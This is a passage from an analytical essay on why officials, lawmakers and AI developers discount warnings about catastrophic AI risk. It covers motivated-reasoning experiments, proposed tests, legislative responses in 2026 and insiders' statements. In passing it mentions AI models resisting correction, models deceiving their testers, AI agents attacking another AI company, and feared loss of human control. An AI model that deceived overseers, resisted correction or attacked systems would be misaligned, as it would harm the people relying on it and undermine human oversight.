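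Thaler checked several alternative explanations. Participants who could revise their guesses moved them more often toward their party's side. Voicing loyalty instead of stating their beliefs would not explain this, because they had already had one chance to give the figure they preferred. He repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result.

The bias is real but modest. The average rating was 57 per cent, and a gap of 9 points around that level corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Duarte's motive reduced her likelihood ratio from 10 to 1.26, a factor of eight. Thaler's participants had little to lose from an unwelcome murder statistic, so an official with a career at stake might be more biased, but assuming a bias as strong as Duarte's would require evidence.

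Thaler's method could also miss someone like her. In his model a wish works like an extra piece of evidence:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + (susceptibility × motive)

The last term can change a belief even when the message contains no information and the middle term is zero. Duarte's last term is zero. She gives real evidence too little weight, but a tenth of zero is still zero, so she would trust both of Thaler's messages equally and appear unbiased.

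In later experiments, reported in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) used the same method to test whether bad news is enough to distort people's reasoning when it does not concern their politics or self-image. More than 1,500 people answered questions on topics such as infant mortality and childhood leukemia survival. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In the same research, participants favored news that suited their party by 5.3 points and news that they had done well on the test by 8.5 points.

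If this applies to AI, people would not reject a warning just because it is unpleasant. Motive would matter more for a researcher who would have to condemn their own life's work, or for an official like Duarte who would have to admit a mistake. But the bad news Thaler used was about strangers, whereas an extinction warning includes the person who reads it. He also tested how people judge news they have already received, not whether they would choose to receive it. He notes in his first paper that the evidence for information avoidance is more consistent than the evidence for biased updating.

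Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary arguments, so they relied on the principle that the order in which an impartial person learns things should not affect her conclusion. In their first study, people read about real American ballot measures and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading reasons for and against. An endorsement from a participant's own party had more than twice the effect of a favorable reason. If party loyalty had biased how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have had more effect when it came first, but it did not. Little and Nunnari concluded that people might be treating their party's endorsement as useful information.

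The second study dropped the party labels and assigned each person to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the material, those arguing in favor were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the measure than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Both groups read the same material and made the same kind of argument, so the larger difference suggests that knowing their side affected how they read.

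Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, may be more prone to this than voters, but they did not test any politicians or activists. If they are right, the head of policy at an AI company should read a safety report before anyone asks her to defend the launch.

### When opposed groups move together

The political scientist Alexander Coppock found that when opposed groups see the same facts, their views usually move in the same direction. If motives made people reject unwelcome evidence outright, the groups' views would stay the same or move further apart. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) cites Coppock's work among several reasons to doubt that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a political scientist trained in the motivated-reasoning tradition, describes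 the author's surprise that in studies of misinformation during the pandemic, beliefs often moved toward the evidence, even among skeptics.

These results count against the idea that evidence has no effect on people who dislike its conclusion, but they are less informative about how much weight such people give it. Duarte also moved in the right direction, from 2 to 2.5 per cent, when she should have gone to 17. Detecting such a shortfall requires a benchmark for how far a person ought to move. *Bayesian or biased?* compared political beliefs with such a benchmark and found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to it. Kahan's account, in which clever people use their abilities to defend their group's view, would predict the opposite.

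### Five tests

One test is to offer an official free information, which she should accept if she lacks evidence but may decline if she is avoiding it. The briefing must also take up none of her spare time, or a busy official will look evasive. Ideally, it would be on the agenda of a meeting she already attends, so that she would have to make an effort to miss it. Few participants in the wilful-ignorance experiments would make an effort to avoid information. Someone who has already heard the arguments many times may decline out of boredom, so the briefing should include something new.

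The most direct test for motive is to hold the evidence fixed and vary the stakes, because Duarte's belief, unlike Pryce's, depends on what she would lose by holding it. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that most scholars now agree that a researcher must manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. It would be hard to do with officials and executives. A scientist who leaves an AI company and then becomes more worried has lost a reason for optimism, but has also changed colleagues and no longer has to watch what he says in public. A company could do better by collecting anonymous risk estimates from employees who become free to sell their shares in different months. They would all have seen the same evidence, so if estimates rose just after each group had sold, selling the shares would be a likely cause.

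**One test holds the stakes fixed and varies the evidence.** Suppose the ministry replaces the study, whose proper ratio is 10, with one whose ratio is 100. An impartial official who trusts the source would now reach 67 per cent instead of 17. Duarte would reach only 3.1 per cent. Pryce might not change his estimate at all if he thinks the company would exaggerate as much as suited it. The test therefore identifies people who lacked evidence but doesn't distinguish Pryce from Duarte. It can also identify reasoned disagreement if the new evidence bears on the point in dispute. For example, someone who expects capable AI to be easy to control should reconsider when a model resists correction.

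Researchers can test whether the source matters by giving officials the same study, under a company's name for some and an independent laboratory's name for others. If the two groups react differently, the source matters to them, though their reasons could be good or bad. If people react the same way to a company, a university and a foreign government, distrust of companies does not explain why they discount the warning.

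**One test is to ask people in advance what evidence would be enough to change their minds.** Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried this with 2,000 Americans and nine political issues. They asked some people what they would think about an issue if a certain fact were true, and told others that it was true before asking what they thought. One such fact was that 19 of the previous 20 years had been the hottest on record, according to NASA. People asked to suppose the facts were true said they would change their minds noticeably, but those told they were true held the same opinions, on average, as people who had been told nothing. The gap came mostly from facts that went against the person's own side.

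Later in the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the first group that the facts were true. People who had said how they would respond to the facts largely did so. Wheaton suggested to UCLA Anderson Review that their earlier answer had constrained them. But the effect was limited to the exact question they had answered, and some of it had worn off a week later. On a closely related question, their views shifted as little as everyone else's. An official who has promised to support incident reporting if a certain test fails may therefore still oppose audits after it does.

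The comparison between imagined and real facts has weaknesses. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found that people treat hypothetical information as less informative than real information. That error would make people promise to change their beliefs too little, so it can't explain why Lilley and Wheaton's participants promised too much. A more serious problem is that the hypothetical group answered for three different values of each fact, which may have led them to think their answers should vary. Some may also have wanted to appear open-minded. Both problems would inflate the promises even if nobody misjudged the evidence, but they don't easily explain why awkward facts produced most of the gap.

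The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Free information | Lower cost of believing | Stronger evidence | Different source | Standard set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Accepts it and changes belief | No effect | Belief changes, then conduct | Little effect | Names one and keeps to it |
| Motivated avoidance | Declines it or hunts for faults | Belief rises | Little effect while any objection remains | Finds a new objection | Won't name one, or moves it |
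| Reasoned disagreement | Accepts it but expects little | No effect | Belief changes if it bears on the disputed point | Little effect | Names a demanding one and keeps to it |
| Distrust of the messenger | Accepts it only from others | No effect | Little effect unless others can check it | Belief changes | Says who must confirm the result |
| Competitive pressure | Accepts it | No effect | Belief may rise, conduct doesn't | No effect on conduct | Says it is already met, but rivals must act too |
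| Scarce attention | Accepts it if it takes no time | No effect | Little effect unless it is brief | Helps if the source can get a hearing | Names one and forgets to check |

Competitive pressure is easy to miss because most of these tests measure belief, and a person under such pressure may already believe the warning. To detect it, the tester has to record what people do as well as what they think, and then find out whether they would act on the warning if their rivals had to do the same.

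### Mixed causes, borrowed excuses and moving standards

Real people rarely fit just one row of the table. Suppose Helen Marsh reads a study with a proper ratio of 10. Her distrust of its source reduces the ratio to 4, and her wish to avoid trouble then halves its weight on the log scale, which leaves a ratio of 2. Starting from 2 per cent, she ends at 3.9. A trusted messenger alone would bring her to 6.1 per cent, and removing only the trouble that believing would cause her would bring her to 7.5. Both together would bring her to 17. Someone who tested one remedy at a time might conclude that neither mattered much.

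An avoider such as Duarte can also say that she distrusts AI companies, and she may be sincere. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people whose wishes about one question also affect their beliefs about related ones, so people with different wishes disagree about whether the news media are biased. Duarte might likewise come to sincerely distrust whoever sends her bad news. It helps to ask her beforehand what would make a source trustworthy. If she names independence from the industry and then rejects an independent laboratory, her distrust probably has another cause, unless she can point to a fault that she had no reason to foresee.

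People can also change their standard of evidence for honest reasons. Suppose an official says in January that she would be alarmed if a model deceived its testers. She expects half of all dangerous models to do so but only 5 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. By June, researchers have found that 40 per cent of harmless models also deceive testers when the test strongly encourages it. The ratio is now 50/40, or 1.25, so she is right to ask for stronger evidence. An observer can check whether she changed her standard before she knew the model's result, and whether she has become equally strict about reassuring results from similar tests.

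Ministers and chief executives are also hard to study because there are few of them and they notice when someone is testing them. An official who knows that researchers are counting refusals will accept the briefing but not pay attention to it. Researchers have run experiments on politicians, but on subjects other than AI risk, and usually with legislators or local officials rather than the few people who make the decisions.

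No published study appears to have used any of these designs to test whether motive affects what officials or AI developers believe about catastrophic risk. Field varied what AI experts read, but not what they stood to lose by believing it. The 2023 adversarial collaboration comes closest to the test of asking in advance, because its participants recorded how the answer to the question about self-copying AI would change their forecasts. Once the answer is known, the Forecasting Research Institute could ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and compare the actual changes with the ones they predicted.

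## What lawmakers and governments did with the warnings

Nobody has run these tests on the people who write AI laws, so the evidence about them is rougher. It consists of campaigners' accounts of their meetings, lawmakers' public statements, experiments that tested politicians on other subjects, and what governments did after a very public warning in September 2026.

### What lawmakers had heard

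Lawmakers can discount a warning only if they have heard it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the author's meetings with British parliamentarians from late 2024 to May 2025. She was working for ControlAI, the campaign group whose lobbying plan Gabriel Alfour devised. Just over a third of the lawmakers were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of them had done little more than ask a chatbot for help with simple tasks such as writing a speech.

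She said the main obstacle was lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. Most of the staff she met wanted to learn more but said they were too busy. Unsolicited emails worked better than she expected, and some people thanked her for her repeated reminders. A third of the lawmakers she briefed agreed to back a public statement acknowledging the risk of extinction and calling for regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

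The objections she heard suggest several different reasons for discounting the warnings. One staff member said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, which suggests little experience of what AI could already do. Some lawmakers suspected company executives of exaggerating to attract investors. One believed that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project, a belief that a better study of AI models would not correct. Others asked how anyone could manage AI when governments had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. They seem to have doubted that action would work, like Tomas Lind when he declines a test because he expects the repair to fail.

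A second account, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory meetings up to February 2026. By then more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement, although staff and MPs who saw an early draft had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She found the first few supporters very hard to win. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and faster after that because supporters introduced her to their colleagues. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, says that about one in two British lawmakers who are briefed go on to give support.

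The core of the briefing stayed the same, so better evidence does not easily explain a rise from one in three to one in two. García Martínez thinks that early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. The sixtieth lawmaker to sign risks less ridicule than the first, and may also take 59 colleagues' signatures as a sign that the claim is sound. The lower risk of ridicule changes only her willingness to speak, while treating the signatures as evidence changes her belief too, perhaps by more than it should, because colleagues who signed partly on each other's account do not provide independent evidence. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

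All these figures come from a campaign that wants to show its method works, and lawmakers chose whether to meet it. Members of the Commons made up 42 per cent of the 140 meetings, or about 59, which is one in eleven of the 650 MPs. If one lawmaker in ten accepted a briefing and a third of those signed, but only one in 20 of the others would have signed after the same briefing, then briefing everyone would win over about 8 per cent, far fewer than a third. Signing also doesn't change any law, and without a control group, nobody knows how many would have signed after reading a letter instead.

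Lawmakers in Washington seem to have been similarly ignorant. In January 2026 an amateur analyst used one language model to collect every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members spoke as if they took human-level AI seriously. They came from both parties, but most of those who worried about human extinction were Democrats. Three of the most worried were a physicist, a computer science graduate and a member studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Members of both parties often talked about China, and for some the race with China was the only concern.

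The scores are noisy, and a politician's silence doesn't reveal what she believes or has heard. Some of the uninterested members were informed. Several of those who took advanced AI most seriously concluded that America should build it faster.

Some members of Congress were already afraid of AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press article that Rep. Dave Min's office republished, describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 at which the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". An expert replied that he didn't think AI would kill people but that the government should fund safety research. The Democrat Maxwell Frost, who apparently believed much of the warning, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place.

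### Too little time to listen

On the day of the roundtable, other members were debating surveillance powers, a war with Iran and the budget of the Department of Homeland Security. Scarce attention can explain inaction even among lawmakers who neither dispute the warning nor want to avoid it. Lawmakers receive more requests than they have time for, so they spend their time where they expect it to do the most good.

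Suppose Helen Marsh thinks the scientists' report has a 5 per cent chance of leading her to a better decision, and that the improvement would be worth 100. Reading the report is worth 5, or about 0.8 for each of the six hours it takes. A note on rural bus services takes half an hour and has a 50 per cent chance of improving a decision by 2. The note is worth 1, so an hour spent on two such notes is worth 2. If she has enough of them to fill her week, she will never open the report, although it is worth five times as much as any single note.

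If one of the scientists offers her the same content in a 45-minute briefing, each hour she spends on it is worth about 6.7, and the briefing should go to the top of her list, even though neither the evidence nor her opinion of the danger has changed. This may be why García Martínez got so many meetings with people who would not have read a technical paper.

But Marsh has to guess the 5 per cent before she has read anything, and a wish not to know could influence her guess. If she guesses 1 per cent instead, an hour of the briefing is worth about 1.3, so she will decline it and say truthfully that she has more useful things to do.

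Lack of time also makes lawmakers less interested in problems they can't solve. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian asked García Martínez what to do, since knowing about the danger would not be enough. García Martínez now explains possible next steps earlier in the conversation. By the calculation above, this makes a briefing more likely to improve a decision, so it can win attention without new evidence of danger.

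### Experiments on politicians

Controlled experiments on politicians are rarer than interviews, and only one of the best-known ones concerned AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators. They randomly varied whether the email used a story or expert information, and measured engagement with the material it offered. Stories drew at least as much engagement as expert information, even though AI is a technical subject. The experiment predates the alarm of 2026 and is now mostly of historical interest. It also measured engagement rather than beliefs or votes, but the result is consistent with the idea that a message has to get attention before its evidence matters.

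*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that tested whether politicians want evidence and use it. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they learned the results. In another, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a mayor's municipality adopted such letters by 10 percentage points.

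These mayors wanted information, believed it and at least sometimes acted on it, as the missing-evidence account predicts. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend no party, and most of the mayors who heard about them still did not change their policy as a result. The step from evidence to action was therefore weak even under favorable conditions.

Politicians are less impartial when evidence touches their ideology. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures comparing public and private providers of services. The politicians often misread figures that went against their existing attitudes. The figures had a correct reading, so a politician could not defend a wrong answer by calling the source implausible. Prior attitudes had more influence when the politicians received more evidence,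 although the researchers had expected the opposite.

The two results are compatible because mayors have no ideological attachment to a tax letter, whereas Danish politicians have argued about private provision for years. These findings suggest that warnings about AI are easiest to convey before parties take sides on them. García Martínez noticed little difference between British parties and said that an interest in computing or environmental problems mattered more. In the United States, the president and many Democrats took opposite sides in September 2026, so further evidence may now meet more resistance.

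### When voters prefer denial

A politician may also fully understand a warning but ignore it because voters don't want to hear it. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025) models two candidates who care only about winning. The candidates know whether a danger is mild or severe, while voters receive imperfect evidence and can choose how seriously to take it.

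Denter's model is about the climate, but the same reasoning can apply to AI. A strict policy costs voters 1 and is a waste if the danger is mild. If the danger is severe, voters lose *d* whatever the government does, and a further *b* if the government fails to adopt the strict policy. Voters also feel hope or dread about the future. Let *t* be the probability they give to the government adopting the strict policy. A voter who is sure that the danger is mild expects to lose *t*, because she may have to pay for a useless policy. One who is sure it is severe expects to lose *d* plus (1 − *t*)*b*. How much better she feels if she believes in the danger is therefore

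comfort of believing = *t* − *d* − (1 − *t*)*b*

Suppose *d* is 0.5 and *b* is 2. If voters think the government is 90 per cent likely to adopt the strict policy, believing is worth 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2, or +0.2. They will probably have to live with the policy anyway, so they would rather think they need it. If they think the policy is only 50 per cent likely, believing is worth 0.5 − 0.5 − 1, or −1, and they prefer to ignore alarming evidence. If *d* is 2, believing is unpleasant even when voters are certain that the government will adopt the policy.

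Suppose voters start with a 20 per cent belief that the danger is severe. With *b* at 2, they want the strict policy only if that probability exceeds one third. Voters who ignore the evidence stay at 20 per cent, so a candidate who proposes the strict policy loses. Both candidates therefore promise the lax policy, although they know the danger is severe. Voters can then see that neither candidate will protect them, which makes the truth even more uncomfortable to believe. An expert who briefed the candidates would accomplish nothing, because it is the voters who are discounting the warning.

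Denter concludes that catastrophic rhetoric can backfire because it raises *d*. That conclusion does not fully apply to AI. In the model, *d* is only the damage that no policy can prevent, whereas people who warn of extinction usually argue that a strict policy would prevent nearly all of the damage. Their warning therefore implies a small *d* and a very large *b*. With *d* at 0.5 and *b* at 20, voters are comfortable believing the warning only if they are about 98 per cent sure that the government will act. On this reading, whether they believe it depends more on their trust in government than on the warning's tone.

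Opinion polls suggest that American voters were concerned about AI in late 2026. In a September poll cited in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. After the November congressional elections, an exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These answers suggest that the public does not punish politicians for mentioning the danger. They are weaker evidence that voters accept the extinction warning. Many people dislike data centers because of electricity bills, and people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having to give anything up. A politician who wanted expensive safety rules might still find voters less willing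 to pay for them.

### Coxon's resignation and the response in Washington

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his equity when he left. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone. Three days after Coxon's post, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

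Many of the proposals that followed were new. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and the Democrat Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency for AI like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a committee devoted to AI. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, quotes a policy adviser who said most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before.

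But many of the bills were older than Coxon's post. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports a committee vote in June. Except for the date of Coxon's post, the later dates in this table come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | A House committee advances Jay Obernolte's bill to put the federal AI standards office into law |
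| 23 July | Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the government suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 23 July | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon publishes his warning |
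| 9 September | Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announce a bill on rogue AI agents, citing the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |

Coxon didn't start the legislative work, though he may have brought it many more supporters. The Gottheimer bill appeared a day after his post, but its sponsors gave a different reason for it, and staff rarely draft a bill in a day.

Opponents responded quickly too. On 13 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. The next day President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for slower development, and Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. He seems to have meant that their request was suspicious, but if the regulation could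 bankrupt them, he would need to show what they stood to gain from it.

Others were suspicious of Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with non-profit groups that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz still seemed to take part of the warning seriously. He called the subject "scary stuff" on television the same week and was working with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on a bill about nuclear and biological threats.

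By 14 September, Congress had dozens of AI bills before it, and none was close to passing (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The House had one more week in session before the elections. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act by then was nearly gone. The only AI bill Johnson planned to bring to a vote that week was a narrow one on data centers.

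### Which explanation fits September

Coxon showed lawmakers who suspected executives of hype that a researcher had given up money to repeat the warning, and that some of his colleagues agreed with him. This made the warning stronger evidence for those lawmakers, so a stronger response was reasonable. Direct evidence of danger can't explain the reaction to his post, because he offered no experiment and no new fact about what AI systems could do.

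Scarce attention could also help explain the reaction. His message took seconds to read, and every lawmaker knew that colleagues, reporters and constituents had read it on the same day. A 200-page scientific survey has neither advantage. If scarce attention mattered, members who already had bills should have responded first, because they had something ready to offer, and Lieu and Sanders did. If it were the whole explanation, interest should have faded once news coverage shifted to other topics, but it was still strong in December. That is weak counterevidence, because there had been more warnings and an election by then.

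Several reasons for discounting a warning can combine in one person. An unnamed senior Democrat, the party's leading member on a House committee, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker also supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about the subject when the committee could do so instead. These remarks express disagreement, distrust, and a shortage of staff time. All three may be sincere, and they reinforce each other, since someone who already thinks the warning is wrong will see little value in having staff examine it.

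Motivated avoidance is harder to detect. If it was at work, people who disliked the warning should have found a new objection when a more credible messenger delivered it, and some critics did switch from questioning the executives' motives to questioning Coxon's. But someone honestly suspicious of organized campaigns would also have questioned Coxon's motives. Johnson's call for patience is equally ambiguous. It could be avoidance, since a Speaker who wants more time to write good rules could meanwhile pass a light requirement to report incidents, and he gave no sign of planning any broader AI law. But he may object to such a requirement on other grounds, or have thought four days were too few even for that.

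Trump's longstanding concern about China fits better with competitive pressure, which doesn't require him to disbelieve the warnings. But his "hoax" remark does express disbelief. He may doubt the danger for his own reasons, or he may believe this because it suits a policy he already favored. His public statements aren't enough to tell which.

In September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face was recent, the researcher Coxon had made a major sacrifice, newspapers were covering both, and every House seat was up for election in eight weeks. A cleaner test would have changed one of these at a time, since each could have moved lawmakers on its own. A lawmaker who demanded action on 9 September might have been frightened by the attack, impressed by Coxon, or worried about an opponent's advertisements.

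Britain provides a partial comparison because it had no general election that autumn. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 15 September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers evidently did not need an approaching election to voice alarm. But British parliamentarians, unlike most members of Congress, had also had nearly two years of briefings from ControlAI, which may have prompted them to speak out.

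### From attention to law

The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump issued an executive order and signed an accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and companies set deadlines of 31 December for each company to have an outside auditor and 31 January for minimum internal standards (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These would be real changes, but no law requires the companies to make them.

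Congress had more will to legislate after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. It also reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own powers. Those leaders may accept the warning completely but not want someone else to be in charge of the response.

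*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion on 4 December and were stronger than earlier ones. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte had not signed on to it. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It had a Republican sponsor, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

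None of these had become law by 4 December. Obernolte still hoped to pass his own summer bill before the new Congress met in January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give the federal AI standards center $100 million a year. Congress was moving faster on more immediate concerns. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits that included protections against the energy costs of data centers. Both parties' leaders in the House supported new limits on chip sales to China, after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal also took up much of the time lawmakers had for AI in early December.

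At least one member's priorities appear to have changed over the year. At the April roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate. After Meta's chief AI officer warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving systems, Common Dreams quoted Ansari as responding that Congress could not wait until 2027 and should pause advanced AI development. She may have changed her mind about the danger, or decided that she could now safely say what she already thought.

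A large majority of Congress could believe the warning, vote for a strict safety law and still fail to enact it. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

Burnham faces no such veto, but Britain has no law on advanced AI either. His government rejected the proposed ban in September and still couldn't agree in October on how far rules should go, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 18 November a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop dangerous development. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary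 session and a regulator able to pause training or prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, currently relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Twelve days later Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the Institute, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In it, the Institute reported no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and described itself as "highly uncertain". The Institute answers to the government and has no AI product to sell, which makes its warning telling. But Burnham had also just spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and an apparently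 AI-assisted cyberattack had forced a ministry to take services offline the week before. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July.

Burnham's response went further than signing a statement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair and cites another 500 million pounds for testing advanced AI and protecting against cyberattacks. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), puts the yearly budget of the equivalent American center at about 10 million dollars, an eighth of the British Institute's. But the only bill Burnham promised was a cybersecurity bill that the government was already preparing.

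European Union lawmakers had already at least partly adopted most of the information-gathering measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. The debate that preceded this focused on discrimination and deepfakes before it turned to extinction. A government can therefore gain useful powers over AI developers without first accepting that AI could kill everyone.

Burnham's main proposal is for the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree that people must always keep control of AI, that developers must report incidents, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. He hopes to conclude the agreement at a summit in November 2027, but admitted to MPs that the world could not wait until then to act.

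## Why developers who believe the warnings keep building

Unlike lawmakers, who can often say that nobody told them about the danger, people who build advanced AI see how it behaves before anyone else does, and some of them describe the risk in public. They are the hardest group to explain with the missing-evidence account, which depends on the assumption that anyone convinced of a danger will act to prevent it.

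### What insiders say

Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic. Common Dreams reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he considered the immediate risk from current models low. He feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors without human guidance.

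His colleague Samuel Marks, who works on supervising highly capable systems and was speaking only for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial incentives and because developers believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He thought existing techniques could only "nudge" AI toward better behavior. As he saw it, the industry's tentative plan was to build AI that could align its successors better than people can align today's models.

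Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board the day after Coxon's post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment, and thought most people could then die. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

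None of the three discounts the warning. They accept more of it than most experts do, and they would learn little from better evidence of danger. Hubinger's judgements that the risk is low now and will be grave later are compatible, and holding both makes it easy to keep building. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, a company that assesses one model at a time may never see a need to stop.

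Coxon knew much of what Hubinger knew but drew a different conclusion. He had joined Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, but he left believing that no company could develop such systems responsibly, however earnest its safety work, unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. The two men seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company or outside it.

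Most of their colleagues have stayed, but that is weak evidence that staying is right. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to develop AI without a catastrophe and attracted staff who shared that aim. Someone who thinks even a careful company makes matters worse is unlikely to apply, and an employee who comes to think so may leave, as Coxon did.

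Some developers reject the warning, so they have no such conflict to explain. Amjad Masad is the chief executive of Replit, which sells programming tools that use Anthropic's models. He doubts that self-improvement will produce a sudden leap in ability and expects obstacles that take years to overcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared fear of extinction by AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees no need for the industry to slow down, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports. Huang would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it. A convincing demonstration of self-improvement, which Hubinger already expects, might change Masad's mind.

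### A race without self-deception

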